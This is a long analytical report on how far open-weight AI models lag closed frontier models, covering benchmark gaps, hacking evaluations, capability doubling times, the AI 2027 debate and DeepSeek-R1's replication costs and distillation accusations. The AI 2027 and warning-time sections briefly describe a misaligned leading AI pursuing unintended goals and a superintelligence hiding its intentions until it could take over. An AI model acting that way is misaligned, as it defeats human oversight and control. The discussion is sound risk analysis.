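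Bad configuration can instead make an open model look worse than it is and so exaggerate its lag. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro on machines it rented and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

The measured lag depends on the choice of tasks, even when nobody has tuned models for them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models trailed by about seven months on that test, compared with four on Epoch's general index. A single fixed set of benchmarks would be too hard for early models or too easy for recent ones, so Cloutier and colleagues divide the years since 2022 into eras and compare models on the benchmarks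 that defined the frontier in each. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up on the previous ones. If so, an index of established tasks will understate the lag on newly possible ones.

All of these measurements date a closed model from its public release or announcement, so they exclude any lead that developers hold in private. Nobody outside the companies knows how large that lead is, and Epoch AI points out that the companies do not always release their most capable models.

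Cost also affects the comparison, because benchmarks usually give each model the same number of attempts or tokens rather than the same budget. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt, and repeated attempts sometimes make up for lower ability. V4 Pro has a much smaller cost advantage over GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model with about the same overall ability. CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

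### When frontier performance fits on a home computer

The best open-weight models need a server that few individuals own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card matched what frontier models had achieved a year or less earlier.

Epoch's scores from May 2026 allow a rough check of this finding. In February 2026 China's Alibaba released a version of Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion weights. Compressed to about 4.5 bits each, they take up about 20 gigabytes and fit on a top-end consumer graphics card. The model scored about 145 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025 with a score of about 147, so the small model was a little over ten months behind. The finding still held, but only narrowly. Epoch presumably tested the version Alibaba hosts, and compressing the model to fit a home computer might lower its score.

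It is less clear whether the lag of about a year still holds in December 2026. A consumer-sized model would have to match GPT-5.2, the closed frontier of December 2025, at about 154 points. The small Qwen is 9 points lower, and Epoch's list, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer estimate for a model of that size. "About a year" is still a reasonable assumption for a scenario, but the evidence for it dates from February.

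### Is the gap closing?

Several findings suggest that the gap is narrowing. Epoch's 2024 estimate, cited by Özcan and colleagues, was 5 to 22 months depending on the task. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag on prominent benchmarks at less than a year and described the gap as narrower than in January 2025. The best evidence of narrowing is the fall in AISI's estimate from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, because the same institute made both measurements. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, fitted trends to data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks models can complete, measured in human working time. It found a lag of 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year, an implausible result that is a good reason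 not to extrapolate them.

Other findings suggest that the gap has grown. Epoch's figure for the average gap rose from three months to four. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew on both public and private tests. The tracker based on the Artificial Analysis index shows almost the reverse, with the gap peaking at 9.8 months in December 2024 and then falling to between 2 and 3.5 months.

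That peak depends heavily on the index. It comes from DeepSeek V3, which the tracker matches with Claude 3 Opus, released about ten months earlier. On Epoch's October 2025 scores, however, V3 was well ahead of Claude 3 Opus. The first closed models to score higher than V3 were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, which would put V3 only three and a half months behind. A trend that starts from V3 could therefore fall steeply or stay almost flat, depending on whose scores the analyst uses.

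Raschka's figures for the lag at release don't form a clear trend either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro 64 days that November. One strong release or a few quiet months can move the figure by a month or two.

When the frontier speeds up, open models' lag in months can shrink even if their gap in capability, measured in points, stays the same. On Epoch's index, the best OpenAI score rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 159 in April 2026, or roughly one point a month. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. If later revisions have not shifted the scale much, the frontier had been rising by more than two points a month since April. A gap of 8 points represents about seven months of progress at the earlier pace but less than four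 at the later one.

Since the start of 2025, the best open-weight models have usually been two to ten months behind the best public closed ones, but the measurements don't establish a trend in this general lag. The gap in hacking ability probably did narrow between 2025 and mid-2026, though Barry's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 gives no sign that the narrowing continued.

### Which figure to use in a scenario

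In a scenario where firms choose between a closed service and a model of their own, the overall lag of six to eight months that CAISI found is a better guide than the two or three months on public indexes, because a firm's work is more like an unpublished test than a familiar one.

In hacking, the best-supported estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, and the upper end suits attacks that an AI system carries out alone over many steps. Applying this range to biological weapons would be a mistake, because AISI says its results don't extend beyond hacking, and the general indexes are weak evidence about any single dangerous skill.

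If the scenario depends on what individuals can run privately at home, the relevant lag is about a year. If it depends on American open-weight models, perhaps because a government has banned Chinese ones, the relevant lag is that of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Raschka's figure for Ergo was 177 days on 3 December, almost twice the figure for K3.1 Pro. A scenario in which AI companies use their strongest models internally to speed up research needs a longer lag than any of these.

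The Government Office for Science's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months matches Epoch's average from October 2025 and is near the low end of later measurements. The 18-month gap in its Transformation Economy scenario is almost twice the longest of the 2026 estimates. A gap that long may still be plausible for 2030, but it would be well beyond anything in the recent record, and a scenario that assumes it should include an explanation of what caused the gap to widen.

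## When a delay of a few months matters

If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, a hospital can work out how long it has to fix its software after the first closed model becomes able to break into it. The hospital faces an absolute threshold, a fixed level of capability that endangers it whatever else exists. An intelligence agency that relies on open-weight models is concerned with the relative gap between its tools and a rival's, because its success depends on how much weaker its own are.

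Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks unaided, an important threshold that Mythos Preview had crossed earlier, but it was well behind the closed models of its own day. According to Z.ai figures that Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a separate timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. With four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 and Mythos 5 another 66. That difference could decide a contest between two agencies over the same network, but it doesn't protect a hospital with unpatched software unless someone uses Mythos 5 to defend it.

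Scenario authors also need a separate date for each dangerous capability, because a general lag is a poor guide to when open models will reach a particular one. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models. TechInformed reports that on 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. Yet K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out in July 2026, so a planner might have expected it to hack as well as the closed models of April.

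### What four months are worth at different speeds

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every T months and a follower is L months behind on the same path. At time t, the leader's capability is C₀ × 2^(t/T), where C₀ is its starting capability. The follower has the capability the leader had L months earlier, C₀ × 2^((t−L)/T). The leader's advantage is the ratio of the two, 2^(L/T).

If a follower is four months behind the leader and capability doubles every seven months, the leader's capability is 2^(4/7), or about 1.5, times the follower's. If capability doubled every month, the ratio would be 2^4, or 16. In both cases the follower crosses any given threshold four months after the leader, but when progress is faster, the leader crosses more thresholds during those four months.

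METR originally estimated that the "time horizon" of AI models doubles every seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which a model is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a stricter 80% reliability standard. It estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks, and 4.0 months for METR's software tasks when the data include Claude Mythos Preview.

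| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Advantage with a 4-month lag | Advantage with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, 2019 to 2025 | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, hacking tasks, late 2024 to February 2026 | 1.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 4.0 months | AISI, from METR's data, late 2024 to Mythos Preview | 2 times | 8 times |
| 2.9 months | METR, since 2024 | 2.6 times | 17 times |
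| 1 month | Hypothetical | 16 times | 4,096 times |

By the latest of these measurements, a four-month lag means the leader can do tasks about twice as long as the follower can. The 2.9-month doubling time is probably a little too short, because METR later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. But all the doubling times may be too long if progress has sped up since they were measured. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's page had not been updated since 8 May when Metavert read it in October, and Epoch's general index has risen about twice as fast since April as it did before. If growth in task length sped up as much, the doubling time would be about two months, and a four-month lag would mean the leader could do tasks about four times as long.

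A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous or profitable. METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity work that a computer can score. Models do worse on messier work, and METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Doubling a model's time horizon may barely help someone who writes fraudulent emails, but it could help an attacker a great deal if it lets them automate the last step of a break-in. The formula also leaves out how many copies of a model each side can run. A leader with ten times the follower's compute can run many more, even if the follower's model is equally good.

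### Whether scenarios can leave open models out

The doubling time is central to a dispute about *AI 2027*, a narrative scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025. In it, a leading American company automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. Open-weight models play almost no part in the scenario, and Andrew Dickson, who is sympathetic to open-source software, objected that this made it untenable.

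Dickson assumed that open models trail closed ones by about a year. In *AI 2027*, developers worry about losing control of the frontier models of 2027 and 2028. In early 2028, one model can plan how to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. On Dickson's assumption, an open model should be able to do the same by early 2029, and its developer could not monitor its users or refuse them access. Some users would run it without safeguards or want to do harm. Dickson concluded that *AI 2027* had to explain either why open models would disappear or why those abilities would no longer be dangerous.

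Kokotajlo replied, without much confidence, that the abilities would no longer matter. He thinks a year is so long during an intelligence explosion that developers that far behind become irrelevant. A minor developer might publish the equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028, though the obvious risks could deter it. By then an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the armed forces. They would probably find any terrorist group building a biological weapon. If they missed one, they would know how to stop the organism, or at least how to keep people alive.

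For the years before the explosion, Kokotajlo instead assumed that open models would not be good enough to make such a weapon on their own and that very few groups want one. Evidence of, say, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the know-how would have made him much more concerned. Whether such groups exist matters a lot, because even a very capable open model adds little to the danger unless someone who wants such a weapon lacks the expertise to make it.

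Dickson's argument is about an absolute threshold, while Kokotajlo's is about a relative gap. A gap protects people only if someone uses the stronger systems to protect them. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026), Dickson answered that this protection would require global surveillance of people who use open models, backed by military force, within about two years. He doubts that any country could impose such surveillance alone. *AI 2027* doesn't mention it, so the scenario leaves out a large political event that it needs, although the objection doesn't prove Kokotajlo wrong about what superintelligent systems could do.

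### Whether stronger systems would contain the danger

Timing is the easiest part of Kokotajlo's reply to check. Defences against a dangerous ability have to work by the time open models catch up with the frontier model that first had it. With a one-year lag, the open equivalent of a February 2027 model arrives in February 2028. The scenario has superintelligence by December 2027, so it would be available for defence two months before the open model. With the four- to seven-month lag that AISI measured for hacking, the open model arrives between June and September 2027, three to six months before superintelligence. The real delay might be longer, because a company in the middle of a takeoff could keep its best models private, but the margin is still thin.

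It also depends on a very fast takeoff. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* has AI research going 25 times as fast as with human researchers alone in August 2027, 250 times as fast in November and 2,000 times as fast in December. At 250 times, four months would contain about 83 years of progress at the human pace, so a follower that far behind would matter little. But these dates are very uncertain. The forecast's central estimate for superintelligence was April 2028, later than in the scenario, with an 80% range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before. A later takeoff gives open models more time to cross dangerous thresholds before a superintelligent defender exists.

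The defenders must also be on humanity's side. In *AI 2027*, the leading system is misaligned by the end of 2027, so it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It might still stop a terrorist's plague if that served its goals, but people could not count on it. Open models would be irrelevant mainly because humans had already lost control. Kokotajlo's reply is reassuring only if the developers solve misalignment first.

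A strong defensive system also doesn't protect people who can't use it. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complained that attackers had gained a near-frontier open model just as most defenders were shut out of the best closed one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a similar problem at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The company used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American frontier models declined to help because of their guardrails. A scenario in which frontier systems counter older threats therefore has to specify who may use those systems and for what.

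Attackers with older models can beat defenders with better ones if fixes reach users too slowly. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, which lags behind the closed frontier, in the interval between the publication of a Firefox browser fix and its arrival on users' machines. The model used the published fixes to find the flaws, and it built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

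The experiment has limits. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed, and similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of compute. Ament and colleagues don't claim to know whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall, but faster updates would have helped here more than a more capable defensive model. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) adds that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Superintelligent systems might overcome both slow updates and this cost, but they would need control over software distribution and a great deal of compute.

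### Warning time

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a more modest case for patience in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of open models and expects that lag to last. If closed models turn out to be aligned while open ones are dangerous, he argues, people will have six months to see the danger and prepare. His argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Other writers call this kind of lag an adaptation buffer. It gives the rest of the world less warning if a developer keeps a dangerous model secret.

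On misuse, Alexander argues that governments rarely pay to prevent a disaster but react strongly to its "first foreshock". He concludes that campaigners should press for early action only where waiting for the foreshock would be too late. That applies to a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it could win, but not to criminal hacking, because governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He expects biological attacks to follow the same pattern as hacking, since AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

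Alexander acknowledges the main objection, that such attacks are so rare, and progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one in between. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If attacks came at random once every two years on average, and their effectiveness doubled every seven months, the chance of no foreshock during that period would be about 7%. With a doubling time of four months it would be 22%, and with one month 69%. The attack rate is invented, and nobody has shown that the deadliness of attacks grows like the length of software tasks AI can complete. Alexander also expects AI to make attacks more frequent, which would lower all three figures, and thinks that hacking alone will alert governments.

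GLM-5.3 came about five months after Mythos Preview, so its release was a partial test of the value of warning. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had been open in April. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert still largely believed this but was nervous about it. The relative calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence for the claim, because defenders had already used the five months to look for flaws, though the October disclosures suggest they had not finished.

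### If progress slows or stops

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded AISI's existing trend, so 2026 has not shown a slowdown, but one is still possible and worth planning for.

Slower progress shrinks the relative gap. If capability took two years to double, a four-month lag would leave the leader only about 12% ahead, and closed systems could hardly police open ones just by being smarter. Defenders would have more time between the arrival of one dangerous ability and the next, and Alexander's foreshock would be more likely to come before a catastrophe.

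If frontier progress stopped altogether, open models would catch up and Kokotajlo's superintelligent defenders would never arrive. The outcome would then depend on how capable AI had become. If progress had stopped before models could help make a biological weapon, wide access would be fairly safe in that respect. Otherwise, anyone with the hardware could have that ability indefinitely. Software defenders could at least work through the flaws that AI at that level can find. Protecting people against a pathogen would be harder, since it requires vaccines and equipment as well as knowledge.

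A slowdown that applied only to the leading companies would shorten the warning time. If they paused for three months while open developers carried on, a lag of four to seven months would shrink to one to four months. Dickson argued that in the ending of *AI 2027* where the leaders slow down to make their AI safe, the world would wait longer for strong defences while open models kept improving. Open models would improve more slowly the more their developers relied on distilling the leaders' models, because a pause would leave those developers with nothing newer to copy.

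## Cheap replication and what DeepSeek-R1 changed

A company that reproduces an AI capability usually pays much less than the company that first developed it. Its chips and training methods are newer, and it can skip many of the first company's failed experiments. The size of this saving largely determines how long the leaders in a scenario can stay alone at the frontier. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which in January 2025 matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

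### Why followers pay less

Some of the saving comes from falling costs that benefit everyone. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips doubled the computing power that a dollar buys about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months. Language models also became cheaper to train. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

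Other savings go mainly to followers. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so knowing in advance which idea worked helps a great deal. Followers learn this from published papers and from staff they hire. Even just knowing that something is possible can persuade them to work on it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

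But leaders can protect some of their advantage. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Leaders also read rivals' papers and hire their staff. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. Followers still have to do research, even when they can copy. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

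### More actors at each level, and a leader further ahead

Pilz and colleagues model who gains when training becomes cheaper. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations of compute, where *f*ₕ represents the price performance of hardware, and algorithms turn that compute into a performance of *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the "access effect"). A given budget also buys more performance, which helps the richest actor too (the "performance effect").

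If hardware costs halve every 24 months and compute requirements halve every nine, as in the two trends from image recognition, the cost of a given capability halves every 6.5 months, or falls about 3.6-fold a year. Suppose a new capability requires a $100 million training run today and three developers keep their budgets fixed.

| Training budget | Wait before it can afford the capability | What the leader's $100 million then buys, at today's prices |
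|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | $100 million of training |
| $10 million | 22 months | $1 billion of training |
| $100,000 | 65 months | $100 billion of training |

Everyone in the table gains the capability within five and a half years, but the leader always has ten times the effective compute of the second developer. If the leader also doubles its spending every two years, a rate Pilz and colleagues cite, its advantage grows from tenfold to about nineteenfold in the first 22 months.

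This advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer build a meaningfully better one. In a contest such as financial trading, however, a very small lead may be enough to win.

In the model, every developer gets new efficiencies at the same time and uses only models it has trained itself. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions later in the paper, and recent evidence suggests that the second matters a lot. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. At the rates above, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of 22 months, but Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models in early 2026. Falling costs alone could explain that lag only if the cost of a capability fell tenfold every four months, or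 a thousandfold a year. Language models may well be improving faster than image recognition did, and the compute gap between individual models is often smaller than the gap between company budgets. Even so, copying probably accounts for a good part of the difference between 22 months and four.

### How DeepSeek made R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek turned its V3-Base model into one that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek had trained V3-Base to predict text, using 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. V3-Base has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

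They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. The tasks had answers that a program could check. A mathematical answer had to match the known result, and code had to pass a set of tests. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm gave every attempt a score of

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

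where r is the attempt's own reward. If four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the reasoning in the correct attempts.

If all 16 attempts fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing about which reasoning works. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek's early trials with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on its main mathematics test, and it saw gains only with larger models.

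Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems V3-Base solved on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%, without any human examples of reasoning to imitate. But the resulting model, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and it did poorly at writing tasks. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

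R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, against 79.2% for o1. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek published both models' scores. R1's advantage over the ordinary version of V3 was much smaller in software engineering, where it resolved 49.2% of the problems on a standard test, against 42.0% for V3. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because checking the answers takes so long.

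### What the cost figures include

The well-known figure of about $6 million is the estimated cost of one training run for DeepSeek-V3, not R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. The report explicitly excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments from this total.

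Many people suspected that DeepSeek was understating this cost, but two outside checks suggest the reported figure is plausible. Epoch AI multiplied six operations per weight per token by 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips could do that in the reported time at only about 23% of their peak speed, so if anything the run was expensive for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the reported number. Neither check is an audit, but they indicate that V3 could be trained at this cost without a secret cluster or a break with known trends.

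R1's own training was cheaper still. Epoch AI estimated in January 2025 that it cost around $1 million. DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000, covering 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data.

| Item | Cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run | $5.576 million | Earlier research, experiments, staff |
| R1-Zero and R1, starting from V3-Base | $294,000 | V3-Base, trials on smaller models, staff |
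| DeepSeek's servers, by an outside estimate | About $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them | Research salaries |

The server estimate comes from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, which credits DeepSeek with access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 of the less restricted H100s. The two training runs together cost less than 0.4% of the estimated spending on servers. DeepSeek shares the hardware with the hedge fund High-Flyer and uses it for other models and for trading, so it would be wrong to charge all of it to R1 either. A company repeating R1 from scratch would have to pay for some research and failures, and nobody has published what that would cost.

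DeepSeek charged customers about $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin, so the price gap is weak evidence of how efficiently either company trained its model.

### The cheap copies and their limits

DeepSeek also used its 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. Training a 32-billion-weight model on them for three passes takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the operations used to train V3, and would cost roughly $4,000 at V3's cost per operation. Generating the examples cost DeepSeek another $10,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the base model, which Alibaba had already paid for.

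| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Distilled, 1.5 billion weights | Distilled, 32 billion weights | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 28.9% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.6% | 83.9% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9% | 33.8% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 32.9% | 16.9% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The smallest model beat GPT-4o at mathematics but clearly lost to it at science and on this programming test. It could fit on a phone, but its mathematics scores badly overstated its overall ability. The 32-billion-weight copy had much more even results. However, all four tests have short answers that a program can check, which is the kind of problem R1's training had favoured.

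Academic groups spent even less in the following weeks. s1 fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning copied from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, and the resulting model solved 57% of the AIME problems. TinyZero, a project from Berkeley, repeated the reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-weight model for less than $30. That model learned to check its own work, but only on arithmetic puzzles. These projects made it very cheap to add a reasoning style to a model that somebody else had trained, but not to train the underlying model.

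### Which scenario assumptions R1 overturned

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing its method or letting users see its full reasoning. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published both its weights and its method. Epoch AI notes that several other developers built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) suggested that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. Before R1, a scenario author could reasonably have assumed that reasoning would stay proprietary. Secrecy can still delay followers, but a scenario in which a major method stays secret for years now has to include an explanation of how.

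R1 also made it hard to assume that limits on chips put Chinese developers years behind. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, a chip built for China to comply with American export rules. It has the same computing power as an H100 but slower connections between chips, so DeepSeek reorganised its training to send less data over them. But DeepSeek had thousands of H800s, so R1 doesn't show what a developer could do without such chips. Epoch AI expects export controls and the huge American data centres now under construction to keep the gap from narrowing much in the next two or three years, and possibly to widen it.

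R1 also weakened a third assumption, that matching a frontier capability takes a frontier budget. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that o1 took ten times as much training compute as R1. A follower's final training run can therefore cost far less than the leader's, but DeepSeek still needed a large cluster and years of research before it could make that run.

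R1 did not remove the leader's head start. OpenAI built a reasoning model first, and Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company starts each new era with a large advance and the others then work out what it did. Nothing about R1 suggests that a follower can avoid that delay. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

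### How far distillation can carry a follower

In its original sense, distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. A company that copies a closed model normally has only the teacher's text, so it sends the teacher many prompts, keeps the answers that pass some check and fine-tunes its own model on them. The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because it includes the steps as well as the result, and Epoch AI suggests that this is why companies such as OpenAI might want to hide it.

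DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model, using the same 32-billion-weight Qwen base model for both. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems. A copy trained on R1's answers solved 72.6%, and training it took far less compute.

Distillation saves less compute across a broad range of abilities. Epoch AI's best guess is that it can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold, but it calls the evidence patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, using a process that included distillation among other methods. People preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. These results show savings in training data and model size, which don't convert directly into savings in compute.

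By the earlier arithmetic, a threefold saving would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to 3.3-fold and cut the expected lag from 22 months to 11. A fivefold saving would cut the lag to between six and seven months. Distillation could therefore explain much of the catching up, but on these numbers a four-month lag would also require copied methods, original research or benchmarks that understate the gap.

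Distillation also has limits that more data will not remove. Small student models lose abilities, particularly factual recall. Leading developers can keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers. And a follower that wants its model to work reliably over many steps probably has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

### The accusations of 2026

Reports that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs began appearing in January 2025. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained answers written by OpenAI models, but say they did not include these answers intentionally. They also tried their method on a Qwen model published before o1 existed. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. This is good evidence that the method works without copying o1's reasoning,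 though it doesn't show what R1 was trained on.

American companies made much larger claims in February 2026. Lawfare reports that Anthropic accused Chinese developers of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude, while Google described one attack of 100,000 queries. In April the White House made the same accusation in a memo. Michael Kratsios, who wrote it, argued that distilled abilities might not last as detection methods improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

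On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

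China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and of trying to suppress competition. Distillation is common, and DeepSeek openly distilled its own model. But defending the practice as legitimate doesn't address the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleged, or how much the Chinese companies gained.

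Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while DeepSeek's small models needed only 4.3 billion. That much data could greatly improve a finished base model, but it would be too little to train one from scratch, since it is less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek-V3 learned from.

Opinions on the result differ more than the evidence justifies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. They also said that American firms were helping to supply Chinese developers with training data, which offers another explanation for some of that progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a July company statement that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier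 but not level with it. Anthropic is both a competitor and an accuser, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's independent one. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

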